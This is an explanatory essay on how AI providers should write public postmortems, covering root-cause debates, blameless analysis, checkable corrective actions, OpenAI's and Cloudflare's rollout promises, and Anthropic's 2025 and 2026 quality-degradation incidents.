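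Allspaw's main complaint about the Five Whys is that each answer leads to only one more question, so the team misses everything else it could have learned at that step. He also thinks that asking why something failed leads too easily to asking who caused it. In his example, a server fails because an engineer didn't know how to use a subsystem, and the investigation traces the failure to a manager who neglected training. Allspaw would ask how the engineer went about the work, what tests gave them confidence and how much time pressure they were under.

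Allspaw himself calls the example a straw man, and the five questions about OpenAI above contain no blame. A careful team can also follow several branches. One reader of the 2012 post wasn't sure the advice applied to the companies where they had worked, because the problems there were cruder, such as important metrics that nobody watched. Allspaw answered that any company should start by asking better questions. He is probably right, but "ask better questions" is harder to follow than "ask why five times", which is largely why people still use the simpler method.

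Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that investigators choose where to stop tracing causes, because they could always add earlier events to the chain. In a passage from her book *Engineering a Safer World* that Kitchen Soap reprints, she writes that they may stop at a familiar kind of event, the first thing they can fix, the point where the information runs out, or a politically acceptable cause. Readers of public reports should watch for the last of these. A company that stops at "a supplier's network failed" avoids explaining why its service depended on one supplier.

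Leveson (2026) writes in *Safety-III*, "There is no such thing as a root cause." She wants investigators to ask why the controls that should have prevented the loss didn't. For OpenAI, those controls would include the test cluster, the checks during the rollout and the separation of the two planes.

Yet looking for root causes evidently hasn't stopped industries such as aviation from becoming safer. In her paper, Leveson describes standard safety engineering as a search for the chain of events and the root cause, and she credits engineers with a spectacular fall in accidents in such industries. But she says that investigations are usually a small part of the work, and she gives most of the credit to finding hazards before anyone gets hurt.

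The critics don't all recommend the same alternative. Allspaw draws on the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who wants investigators to understand how things usually go right. Leveson spends much of her 2026 paper attacking Hollnagel's approach because she thinks success makes people overconfident.

Defenders of root-cause analysis reply that it stopped meaning a search for one cause long ago. Bill Wilson commented on Allspaw's 2012 post that when he started work in the nuclear industry, in about 1994, his training had already taught him to expect two or three root causes, plus contributing ones. Hochstein acknowledges in *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) that a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive doesn't assume a single cause, but he still thinks it reflects a misunderstanding of how complex systems fail. He argues in *Labeling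 a root cause is predicting the future, poorly* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) that the next incident will be a surprise, so companies should get better at handling surprises in general.

That may be good advice for engineers deciding how to spend next year's budget. Customers reading a postmortem have a narrower interest. They want to know about the weaknesses that have just hurt them, and both sides of the dispute would tell them about more than one. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether one of those weaknesses deserves a special name. It doesn't need one, and a summary without the term can be almost as short:

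> A new monitoring service overloaded the systems that manage our clusters. Our programs then couldn't find one another, because their address lookups depended on those systems. Recovery took over four hours, mainly because we needed the same systems to remove the service.

### Why "human error" is an incomplete answer

Investigators who look for a single cause often end up blaming a person. In slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, Leveson notes that operators appear in the chain of events for almost every accident, so an investigator can always pick something they did. But people often make mistakes without causing a disaster, so "human error" doesn't explain why a particular mistake did so much damage.

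For example, a Comair flight crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after its crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short. The plane had no mechanical fault, and the pilots had also broken a rule against unnecessary conversation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, lecture slides on Leveson's method of investigation, lists what else had gone wrong. Construction had changed the route to the runway, and the crew's chart didn't show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, which left it out of the flight papers. One tired air traffic controller was doing two jobs and didn't check that the plane was in the right place. If the airline had dismissed the pilots and changed nothing else, the next crew would have had the same chart.

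A blameless postmortem applies this reasoning to software. The writer describes what people did, what they knew and why their actions seemed sensible, and treats a mistake as something to explain. The aim is partly practical, because engineers who expect punishment will leave out the details that investigators need most.

It also helps to correct for hindsight because, as Cook points out, warning signs look much more obvious once people know how an accident ended. After API servers fail, it is easy to write that the engineer should have checked their load. In December 2024, OpenAI more usefully explained that its main worry before the rollout had been processor and memory use, and that it had measured both. Readers can then see how competent people missed the danger and consider whether their own checks have the same gap.

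In its account of its 2017 storage outage, AWS reported that an employee had entered a wrong input, that this one input could remove a large amount of capacity, and that AWS had little recent practice in restarting the affected subsystems. The last two facts are more useful than the first, which on its own would mainly suggest typing more carefully.

A blameless report should still mention the people involved. Readers need to know whether a person or an automated system made a change, and whether anyone reviewed it. The writer can give a role, such as "the engineer on duty", without a name.

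Some people worry that blameless analysis leaves no one accountable. A review of safety at Air France, quoted by Kitchen Soap, gives this worry some support. The reviewers, who included Hollnagel, heard repeatedly that managers had no power to hold pilots accountable for improper actions, and that a small share of captains routinely ignored some rules. So a company may need ways to deal with deliberate misconduct, but it can do that outside the postmortem, since the public has little use for the details. The company remains responsible to its customers, whichever employee was involved.

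### What research finds about causes in AI services

Two studies by Microsoft researchers and their colleagues give a wider view because they use unpublished internal records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Its analysis of causes includes only severe incidents with a detailed explanation on file, and it omits the number of these incidents because of company policy.

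*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models for customers. The largest category is the inference engine, the software that loads a model and processes requests.

| Cause | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as faulty machines and networks | 27.2% | 20% |
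| Configuration | 24.5% | 16% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | No such category |
| Inference engine | No such category | 60% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% | No such category |
| Operations | 12.7% | 4% |

Much of the difference between the two columns comes from how the papers define their categories rather than from the services. Ranganathan and colleagues count wrongly configured deployment templates as infrastructure failures. Moving these incidents, of which there were about eight, to configuration would raise its share from 16% to 21% and lower infrastructure to 15%. They also put timeouts and exhausted resources under the inference engine, where these make up 69% of that category. A timeout is closer to a symptom than a cause. Chen and colleagues instead treat slow responses as a symptom and look for the cause elsewhere.

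Both teams gave each incident only one cause. Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent. Ranganathan and colleagues chose whichever came first in the incident's written summary, so the order of an engineer's sentences could decide the result. OpenAI's summary of its December outage begins with a deployment, so that rule would probably classify the outage under operations. The statistics would then omit the missing DNS protection and the lockout. People labelling the incidents agreed closely in both studies, scoring 0.93 and 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that corrects for chance. They could agree this closely even if incidents had several causes, because the scores measure only how consistently they applied the rules.

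"Human error" is an incomplete explanation here too. Chen and colleagues mostly blame human mistakes for operation errors and for the 13.1% of incidents that involved wrong settings. In one case, during maintenance, engineers configured far fewer copies of a model than the service needed. A provider explaining that outage in public should also say why its software accepted such a low number.

The same goes for the 14.1% of incidents that Chen and colleagues attributed to customers. If one customer's unusual requests can overload a service for others, the provider should explain why it had no limit that would have blocked those requests.

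Data on how incidents were detected is probably more useful to report writers than the shares of causes. In Chen and colleagues' broader sample, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may account for some of the gap. Ranganathan and colleagues found that monitoring missed about 26% of their severe incidents in 2025. Providers should therefore expect readers to ask who noticed the problem first.

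Both studies also show why how an incident ended can be weak evidence of its cause. In Chen and colleagues' study, code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of all the severe incidents by changing the code. They often preferred something faster, such as going back to an earlier version. In 75 of the 156 incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues examined, engineers took no action or only watched until the trouble passed. A provider that did the same can't cite a successful repair as evidence for its explanation, so it should say what other evidence it has.

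## Listing corrective actions that outsiders can check

In *Elevated Error Rate on ChatGPT* (2025), a write-up of an outage on 15 July 2025, OpenAI promised that critical configuration changes to one service would go to a single cluster first, and that automated checks would halt the rollout if availability fell there. After its outage of 3 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) promised to enhance "safeguards on production rollouts". Both promises are meant to stop a bad change from spreading too fast, but customers can check only the first. If a bad change to that service reaches every cluster at once, they will know that the safeguard is missing or broken. The second promise doesn't specify a change, so no future outage could show that OpenAI had failed to make it.

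### Five tests of a corrective action

Readers can ask five questions about each action in a postmortem:

1. Does it answer a cause that the provider has named? After its June 2025 outage, OpenAI blamed part of the delay on the lack of an emergency tool for reconnecting servers, but it didn't promise to build one. It wrote only that it was "prioritizing improvements in recovery speed".
2. Does it say what will be different? "Stricter reviews" doesn't. A rule that two engineers must approve every routing change does.
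3. Is it finished? In June 2025 OpenAI listed completed and ongoing work separately. After the outage of 25 July 2026, OpenAI put everything in one list of things it had "implemented or are working on", so readers can't tell which is which.
4. If it isn't finished, when is it due?
5. How will the provider know whether it worked?

In eight write-ups of outages between February and July 2026, OpenAI listed 30 improvements but gave no due dates. For 23 of them, it promised to improve, enhance, strengthen, expand or harden something. It came closest to answering the fifth question after an outage on 19 July, when it promised to validate that its services could withstand losing one copy of a database.

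According to the Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*, written for hospitals, a process measure confirms that staff carried out an action, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked. If the action is to roll out configuration changes gradually, a process measure could be the share of changes released that way, and an outcome measure could be the largest share of users that any bad change reached in the next six months. Process measures are quicker to collect, so a provider can often publish one within weeks.

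Google gives its own engineers similar advice. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, draw on thousands of the company's postmortems. They want each action to be actionable (it starts with a verb and produces a result), specific (its scope is narrow) and bounded (anyone can tell when it is finished). They give an example of each:

| Property | Poor wording | Better wording |
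|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Investigate the monitoring | Add an alert for whenever the service returns more than 1% errors |
| Specific | Fix whatever caused the outage | Make the address form handle invalid postal codes safely |
| Bounded | Make sure an engineer checks the database schema before updating it | Add an automatic check that runs before anyone submits a schema change |

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, also warns against actions worded as "Improve" or "Make better", because nobody can measure whether they have happened. It says every action should have an owner and a tracking number. The public report can leave those out, since customers will hold the AI company responsible, whoever does the work.

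OpenAI's outage of 10 February 2026 provides a promise to rewrite. Paid ChatGPT users had more errors than usual for 105 minutes because one group of servers running GPT-5.2 was short of capacity. OpenAI (2026) explained that the group had not fully recovered after an earlier reallocation of servers. Its first promise was "improvements to capacity reconciliation and visibility". A checkable version might read as follows, with invented figures and dates:

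> **Pending, due 31 March 2026.** This group of servers stayed below its planned size after we reallocated capacity. Software will compare every group with its planned size every five minutes. If a group is more than 5% short for 15 minutes, the software will alert an engineer and block any move that would shrink the group further. We will test this by deliberately taking servers out of use and post the result here by 15 April.

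OpenAI might not want to publish the 5% threshold. Leaving it out wouldn't make the promise much harder to check, because customers would still know in April whether OpenAI had posted the test result.

### Preventing, detecting, containing and recovering

Corrective actions can help at different points in an incident:

| Aim | What the action does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stops the fault from happening again | OpenAI turned off automatic daily updates on its GPU servers in June 2025 |
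| Detect | Alerts engineers sooner | An alarm for a sudden fall in the number of audit records |
| Contain | Limits how many users the fault can reach | Trying a change on one cluster first |
| Speed recovery | Gives engineers a faster way to end the harm | Emergency access to an overloaded control plane |

Lunney and colleagues use similar categories, plus three for work on the current incident, such as restoring lost data. They warn against devoting the whole plan to making a repeat impossible, since a fix that halves the length of the next outage may be ready much sooner. They also advise against alarms for the exact signal that would have revealed the last failure, because the next one will probably look different. An alarm based on what users experience, such as failed logins, detects many more faults.

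OpenAI's plan after its outage of 4 March 2026 is lopsided in this way. API requests failed or slowed down for about 30 minutes. OpenAI (2026) explained that a circuit breaker, a safeguard that stops an operation when something looks wrong, had paused some changes to how its servers were divided among models. Meanwhile, other software used outdated information to add more changes to the queue. When the circuit breaker released the changes, they all ran at once and took many model servers out of service. Three of OpenAI's four promises are mainly about noticing such problems sooner. The fourth is the best because it would stop queued changes from running in large batches after a long pause, and outsiders could tell from a later incident if it had failed. None of the four would make recovery faster, although engineers had to reassign servers by hand.

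A case in Google's handbook shows the value of containment. Engineers retried a failed job that was meant to retire one rack of machines. The first attempt had already dealt with those machines, so the list of machines to erase was empty. The software treated the empty list as having no restriction and within minutes erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Few users noticed, because Google had enough spare capacity elsewhere. Three years later a similar incident took some of these machines out of service again, but Google reports that the actions from the first postmortem made it much smaller.Ing those actions only by whether the failure recurred would have missed that improvement.

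Cloudflare's outage of February 2026 had almost the same flaw. Cloudflare found that its clean-up program had sent a request with an empty value, which another program read as a request for all customers' address blocks instead of only those due for deletion. Lunney et al. quote a colleague's remark that incidents seldom repeat but sometimes "rhyme", and advise teams to look through old postmortems for similar cases. Public reports let teams do this with other companies' incidents too.

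### Why a built-in safeguard is stronger than a reminder

Hospitals have a ranking for corrective actions that works fairly well for software. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed it in 2001 from an older scheme for protecting workers. It is now part of RCA2 ("root cause analyses and actions"), a method of investigating harm to patients. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide to the method, *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, ranks actions as stronger if they rely less on people remembering to do the right thing.

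IHI's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) applies the ranking to a patient who slid off a chair in the shower. The table lists that example alongside possible actions after OpenAI's outage of 14 July 2026, when a routing change sent far too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity.

| Strength | After the fall | After the routing change |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Use a shower chair with secure straps | Limit how much traffic anyone can move at once |
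| Intermediate | Have extra staff help patients at risk of falling | Alert engineers automatically to unexpected shifts |
| Weaker | Retrain staff in how to shower patients | Ask the engineer to confirm the change |

OpenAI promised versions of all three. The limit is the most valuable because it still works when the engineer is tired or rushed, or when a program makes the change. People soon learn to click through confirmation prompts. OpenAI also plans to show engineers a preview of each change's effects. This should help more than a bare prompt, since an engineer who believes a change is safe will confirm it.

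Training is weak for a similar reason, and its benefit is lost when staff leave. IHI accepts training and new policies as temporary measures or alongside something stronger, but says every review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. By that standard, the "operational playbook enhancements" that OpenAI promised after 10 February are not enough on their own.

"Tangible involvement by leadership" doesn't belong among the stronger actions, where IHI's ranking places it, because executives can forget things as easily as anyone else. A statement that reliability is now a provider's top priority shouldn't count as a corrective action.

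Safeguards built into software can fail without anyone noticing, as OpenAI's block on a faulty configuration did on 25 July 2026. A provider that announces a safeguard should say how it tests it. After the December 2024 outage, OpenAI promised to roll out bad changes on purpose to check that its systems would catch and reverse them. Outsiders could check that promise if OpenAI published, say once a year, how many of these tests it ran and how many of the bad changes its systems caught.

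Safeguards can also cause problems. In Surfing Complexity's *Action item template* (2024), Lorin Hochstein asks engineers how they will find out if a completed action contributes to a later incident. Two examples are the March circuit breaker, which OpenAI had installed for protection, and the faulty clean-up program in Cloudflare's February outage, which was meant to replace a risky manual process.

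### What OpenAI has promised since 2024

OpenAI has promised safer rollouts after at least seven outages. It made the first and broadest promise in *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). Six months later, an incorrect routing rule sent API traffic to the wrong internal service for 13 minutes, and most requests to one of OpenAI's main API addresses failed. OpenAI promised safer rollouts a second time in *Increased errors in the API* (2025).

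In February 2026, OpenAI changed how its services store and check their feature settings. The change passed internal tests but failed in production, and repeated login attempts then slowed the recovery. OpenAI (2026) traced June failures in ChatGPT, Codex and the API to a new configuration, which made one service keep opening connections to a shared system until that system ran short of capacity.

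The table uses the dates in California, so the outage of 3 June 2026 UTC appears under 2 June.

| Outage | What OpenAI changed | What it promised about rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Telemetry configuration | Phased rollouts for all infrastructure configuration changes |
| 24 June 2025 | Network routing rule | Staged rollouts and stricter reviews for network configuration |
| 15 July 2025 | A value that several services shared | One cluster first, with automatic halts, for critical changes to one service |
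| 3 February 2026 | Storage and checking of feature settings | Better safeguards on production rollouts |
| 2 June 2026 | Configuration of an internal service | Stronger validation, small-scale trials and rollout controls |
| 14 July 2026 | Routing of web traffic | Stronger rollout controls and a limit on traffic shifts |
| 25 July 2026 | Configuration incompatible with a running service | Longer testing and monitoring before a change reaches all users |

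The June 2025 promise is the best evidence that OpenAI was slow to keep its December 2024 promise, which said that all infrastructure configuration changes "moving forward" would follow a phased process. Network routing rules are surely infrastructure configuration, so if OpenAI still needed to introduce staged rollouts for them in June, the December process didn't yet cover them. The July 2025 promise suggests another gap, although OpenAI might not have counted that shared value as infrastructure.

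The 2026 promises are harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote about strengthening rollout controls and extending monitoring periods, which suggests that it already had both. It may have kept its earlier promises and found that the controls weren't good enough. The systems also differed, so a rollout process that monitors for overloaded clusters, as OpenAI promised in 2024, wouldn't necessarily detect that a routing change was sending too much traffic to a few servers.

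Outsiders also see only the bad changes that safeguards fail to stop. Suppose a company makes 10,000 configuration changes a year, 20 of which could cause an outage. If gradual rollouts stop 90% of those 20, the company will have two outages. If it then makes four times as many changes, it will have eight, even though the safeguard works as well as before. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many configuration changes it makes each year and how many its rollout system stops.

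In December 2024, after an outage in which engineers couldn't get into an overloaded control plane, OpenAI promised "break-glass" access, a way for engineers to reach the control plane's API servers in any circumstances. Six months later, missing break-glass tools lengthened another outage, but those tools were for a different job. Individual servers had lost their network routes, and access to the control plane would probably not have restored them. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full and still had the second problem. If it had asked in December which other failures could lock its engineers out, it might have built a tool for both.

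After at least three outages, OpenAI has also promised to get better at moving work between regions. On 26 December 2024, a power failure at a supplier's data centre caused error rates above 90% in ChatGPT and several other products, and ChatGPT took 7 hours 40 minutes to recover fully. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions but needed the supplier's staff to switch to them. OpenAI wrote in *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024) that "in the coming weeks" it would embark on a major project to make switching much faster and bring it under its own control. This was one of the few promises with any kind of date, though OpenAI gave the date for starting the work, not for finishing it.

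Nineteen months later, on 19 July 2026, OpenAI lost a database copy in one region, and its automatic systems didn't move enough traffic elsewhere. Engineers moved it by hand, and service was back about 19 minutes after they started. Four days later, a supplier's maintenance system removed network routes, and engineers began moving traffic after 65 minutes. OpenAI (2026) then promised to run more of its critical services in several regions. By July 2026, OpenAI's engineers could evidently redirect at least some traffic themselves, so the earlier project may have produced results. But the faults were different, and OpenAI hasn't said what became of the project, so readers have to guess. In twelve write-ups after that of 11 December 2024, OpenAI never reports progress on an earlier promise.

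### How Cloudflare reported back

Cloudflare's network failed for about two hours on 18 November 2025 and for 25 minutes on 5 December. The second outage affected 28% of the web traffic it handles. Both times, a configuration change reached the whole network within seconds. In its report on the second outage, published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) admitted that it hadn't finished the repairs it had told customers about after the first, and that they would probably have helped. It froze changes to its network in the meantime and promised details of all its projects before the end of the following week.

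The details came on 19 December, about a week late. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set three goals for the end of March 2026. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that the work was finished. The table compares the goals with what Cloudflare says it delivered.

| Goal for the end of March 2026 | What Cloudflare reported on 1 May |
|---|---|
| Gradual, monitored rollouts of configuration on all production systems | A new tool, Snapstone, provides these, and "in most cases" changes no longer reach the network instantly |
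| Suitable behaviour when a part of each product fails | Critical products keep using the last working configuration where possible |
| Emergency access for the right people | Backup access to 18 key services, and a drill on 7 April with more than 200 staff |

Cloudflare also wrote a set of mandatory engineering rules, drawn partly from its outages. One bans a programming shortcut that made a program crash in November instead of handling an error. AI reviewers check all new code against the rules and flag possible violations for people to examine. These checks are much stronger than a written guideline, though a person can still approve code that breaks a rule.

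Cloudflare published its goals, so readers can see where it fell short. It finished in April, after the deadline, and reported covering "most cases" when its goal was "all production systems". It also reported more on what it had built than on the results. Cloudflare argues that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems stopped it. That is plausible, but Cloudflare could have supported it by reporting how many bad changes Snapstone had already caught.

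The May report also omits the outage of 20 February, which happened during the programme. After that outage, Cloudflare promised three repairs, including software that stops too many addresses from being withdrawn too quickly, and linked each repair to part of the programme. It also said that a system for quickly restoring earlier settings was not yet in use. Snapstone may be part of that system, but Cloudflare doesn't say, so customers who lost service in February can't tell whether the three repairs are finished. A follow-up should cover each item on the original list and anything the provider added later.

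Even so, Cloudflare has published far more about its promises than OpenAI has about its own. If an unreadable configuration file takes down Cloudflare's whole network again, customers will know which safeguard to ask about.

### Do public dates encourage easy fixes?

Some engineers would object to putting deadlines in a public report. A team that has to show progress by March will choose work it can finish by then, such as a new alarm or a training session, over a redesign that could take a year. Missed deadlines are embarrassing, so managers may also choose vague wording or rush out a change that needs more testing.

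Some important repairs take a long time. Hochstein's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) makes this point about the repairs Cloudflare hadn't finished by then. After the February outage, Hochstein added that companies have to accept a known risk until the solution is ready. If Cloudflare had hurried to meet its deadline, it might have caused more outages, although there is no evidence that the deadline had anything to do with the February one.

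But work without dates tends to be delayed too. Lunney and colleagues call lack of follow-up the most common weakness in Google's postmortems. They found that Google's teams closed high-priority actions faster on average, but that among the actions still open, those in the second-highest priority level were almost as old as those in the lowest. Once a team has put off an important repair, its priority apparently has little effect on whether it gets finished.

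IHI suggests that hospitals measure both the share of actions they finish on time and the share that are rated stronger or intermediate. This is a sensible way to discourage easy fixes, because a team that finishes ten training sessions on schedule would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. An AI provider could publish both figures once a year.

For a long project, the provider can give a firm date for a temporary safeguard and for its next progress report, with only an estimate for the whole. After December 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was "investing in systems" to make its services less dependent on the control plane. With invented dates, it could have written:

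> We are redesigning our clusters so that programs can find one another when the control plane is down. This work will probably continue until late 2025. As an interim fix, by 31 January 2025 we will make each machine keep using its saved addresses if it cannot get new ones. We will test this fix by switching off the control plane in one cluster. We will report on both changes here by 31 March 2025.

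The progress report should come soon enough for someone to act on it. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from a US association of hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the investigation's last meeting. It also recommends checking that staff have kept to the changes for 12 to 18 months. A cloud provider might find at the later check that someone has switched off a safeguard because it slowed releases.

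Providers should also be free to drop an action. Lunney and colleagues tell engineers to close items they will never have time for, because these distract from the rest, and IHI says managers who reject an action should record the reason. A public list can label such actions "dropped" and explain in a sentence why they were dropped and what the provider will do about the risk instead.

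## Reporting worse answers and changed behaviour in AI models

Most of the failures described so far produced errors that software could count. In August 2025, Anthropic's servers sent some requests for one Claude model to machines set up for a different purpose. Users still got replies, but some were poor. A report on degraded quality has to do more than a report on an outage, because users know when they can't log in but may blame their own question for a poor answer.

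### Why ordinary monitoring misses these faults

When a model gives worse answers, an alarm that counts failed requests won't go off, because the requests still succeed. To notice the fault, a provider has to judge the answers themselves, usually with evaluations, which are scored sets of test tasks. But scores vary even when nothing is wrong. A model chooses each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

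Suppose a model passes a share p of its test tasks, and engineers run n tasks before a change and n different ones after it. The standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is

√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

When a model passes about 70% of tasks, the difference between two test runs of 500 tasks each has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a real drop of three points would look like ordinary noise. For that drop to be twice the standard error, engineers would need about 1,900 tasks in each run. A fault that hits 0.8% of requests and lowers their pass rate by 50 points reduces the overall score by only 0.4 points, and engineers would need more than 100,000 tasks in each run to detect it by the same standard. Reusing the same tasks in both runs helps, but small faults remain hard to find.

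Complaints are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic confirmed one of its August faults, Willison (2025) pointed out that complaints about models getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. People ask harder questions as they get used to a product, and they remember its failures. Users began complaining to Anthropic in early August 2025, but the company did not start investigating until late that month because it had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

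The wording of status pages adds to the confusion. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an incident entry from 27 November, was about failed requests. A month earlier, OpenAI opened an entry called *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) and wrote only that it was investigating "a potential issue", so customers couldn't tell whether the model was failing, slow or giving worse answers.

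### What a quality report must add

A report on degraded quality needs seven things that an outage report can often leave out or treat briefly.

| What to state | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model and its exact version | Check whether they used it |
| Whether the fault was in the model, the harness or the servers | Work out whether their own software was exposed |
| The platforms affected | Rule the fault in or out if they buy the model through another company |
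| The dates of each change | Find the work they did in that period |
| Symptoms that users can recognise | Tell this fault from an ordinary mistake |
| The evaluations that missed it | Judge whether the provider would notice a repeat |
| Whether the change was deliberate | Decide whether to expect more like it |

A model's name is not always enough to identify it. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the older one. OpenAI's document on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls them the August and July versions. A later complaint that "GPT-5.6 Sol got worse" could be about either version.

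Users may also need to recheck their work. They can resend requests that failed during an outage, but after a month of degraded quality, they may have faulty code in their products and not know which parts to review.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) on 17 September. The three faults overlapped.

The first problem began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that the company was preparing to handle a million tokens of text at once. About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers made the problem much worse. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, its later messages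 probably went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

The second fault began on 25 August, after someone misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

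The third problem was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPUs. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens before choosing one, and the bug sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a 97% chance of completing a sentence about the capital of France. If "Paris" is dropped, the software has to choose among answers that together had a 3% chance.

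This happened because some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem had also been hiding this one. Engineers removed it in late August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying fault. The deeper bug then affected Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It was very hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

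This explanation includes almost everything in the table above. The breakdown by platform is particularly useful. At its peak, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The other two faults didn't affect outside platforms. A company that used Claude through Google and had noticed worse answers could therefore look for the cause elsewhere.

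### What users heard before the postmortem

Anthropic posted its first notice about worse answers on 29 August, according to IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). It said Opus 4.1 had been affected from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, and listed the symptoms as lower intelligence, malformed answers and trouble using tools in Claude Code. It blamed a new version of the software that runs its models, which it said it had rolled back for Opus 4.1 and was rolling back for Opus 4.

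The dates match the second fault in the postmortem, so this was almost certainly the same problem. But Sonnet 4 had that fault for four more days, and the notice covered only the Opus models. By bad luck, on the day Anthropic told users that it had dealt with one quality fault, its traffic change made another much worse. A Sonnet 4 user who read the notice and then got bad answers on 31 August had good reason to think the model was working properly.

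The next notice, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), appeared at 00:15 UTC on 9 September. Anthropic gave the models and dates for two faults that it described as resolved, and promised another update by the end of the week. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the list of models and promised a postmortem for the following week, which it delivered.

In that notice, Anthropic wrote that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be true of the whole month, but it would have given a Claude Code user the wrong impression. The company also wrote that it had rolled out a fix, but according to the postmortem, the last parts of the rollout finished by 18 September. Some customers may still have been affected after reading that the problem was over.

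An angry blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), called for the change logs, the routing percentages and the exact rollout times. Its author suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality on purpose to cope with demand. Eight days later, Anthropic published the percentages and most of the dates, and wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The denial is more convincing here than in the earlier short notice, because the detailed explanation lets outsiders check whether the three faults fit what users saw.

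### Why Anthropic took so long to find them

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A wrong token in the middle of a program may add a few steps without changing the final score. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most conversations unless users had sent them in as feedback. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

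Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating feedback. The second is the most specific, and it directly addresses the routing fault, because a test that bypasses the routing software can't detect misrouted requests.

Readers disagreed about whether this was enough. Willison was glad of the detail, and the software engineer Tim Kellogg called it "the minimum level of transparency" in *Anthropic full postmortem* (Kellogg, 2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a more specific objection from Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News. He noticed that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, so a person would have to read them, and that Anthropic's plans relied mainly on more evaluations. His objection is reasonable,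 because an automatic test could check before every release that the most likely token is still on the list, without judging the quality of an answer. Anthropic did add a check of this kind for the second fault; it looks for unexpected characters.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, on 23 April 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced complaints about another decline to three changes. All three were in the harness around the models, so they affected Claude Code, Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents), but not the API.

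| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster return to old sessions |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter answers |

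The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent on most tasks. Users disagreed, and Anthropic now calls the change to medium effort "the wrong tradeoff".

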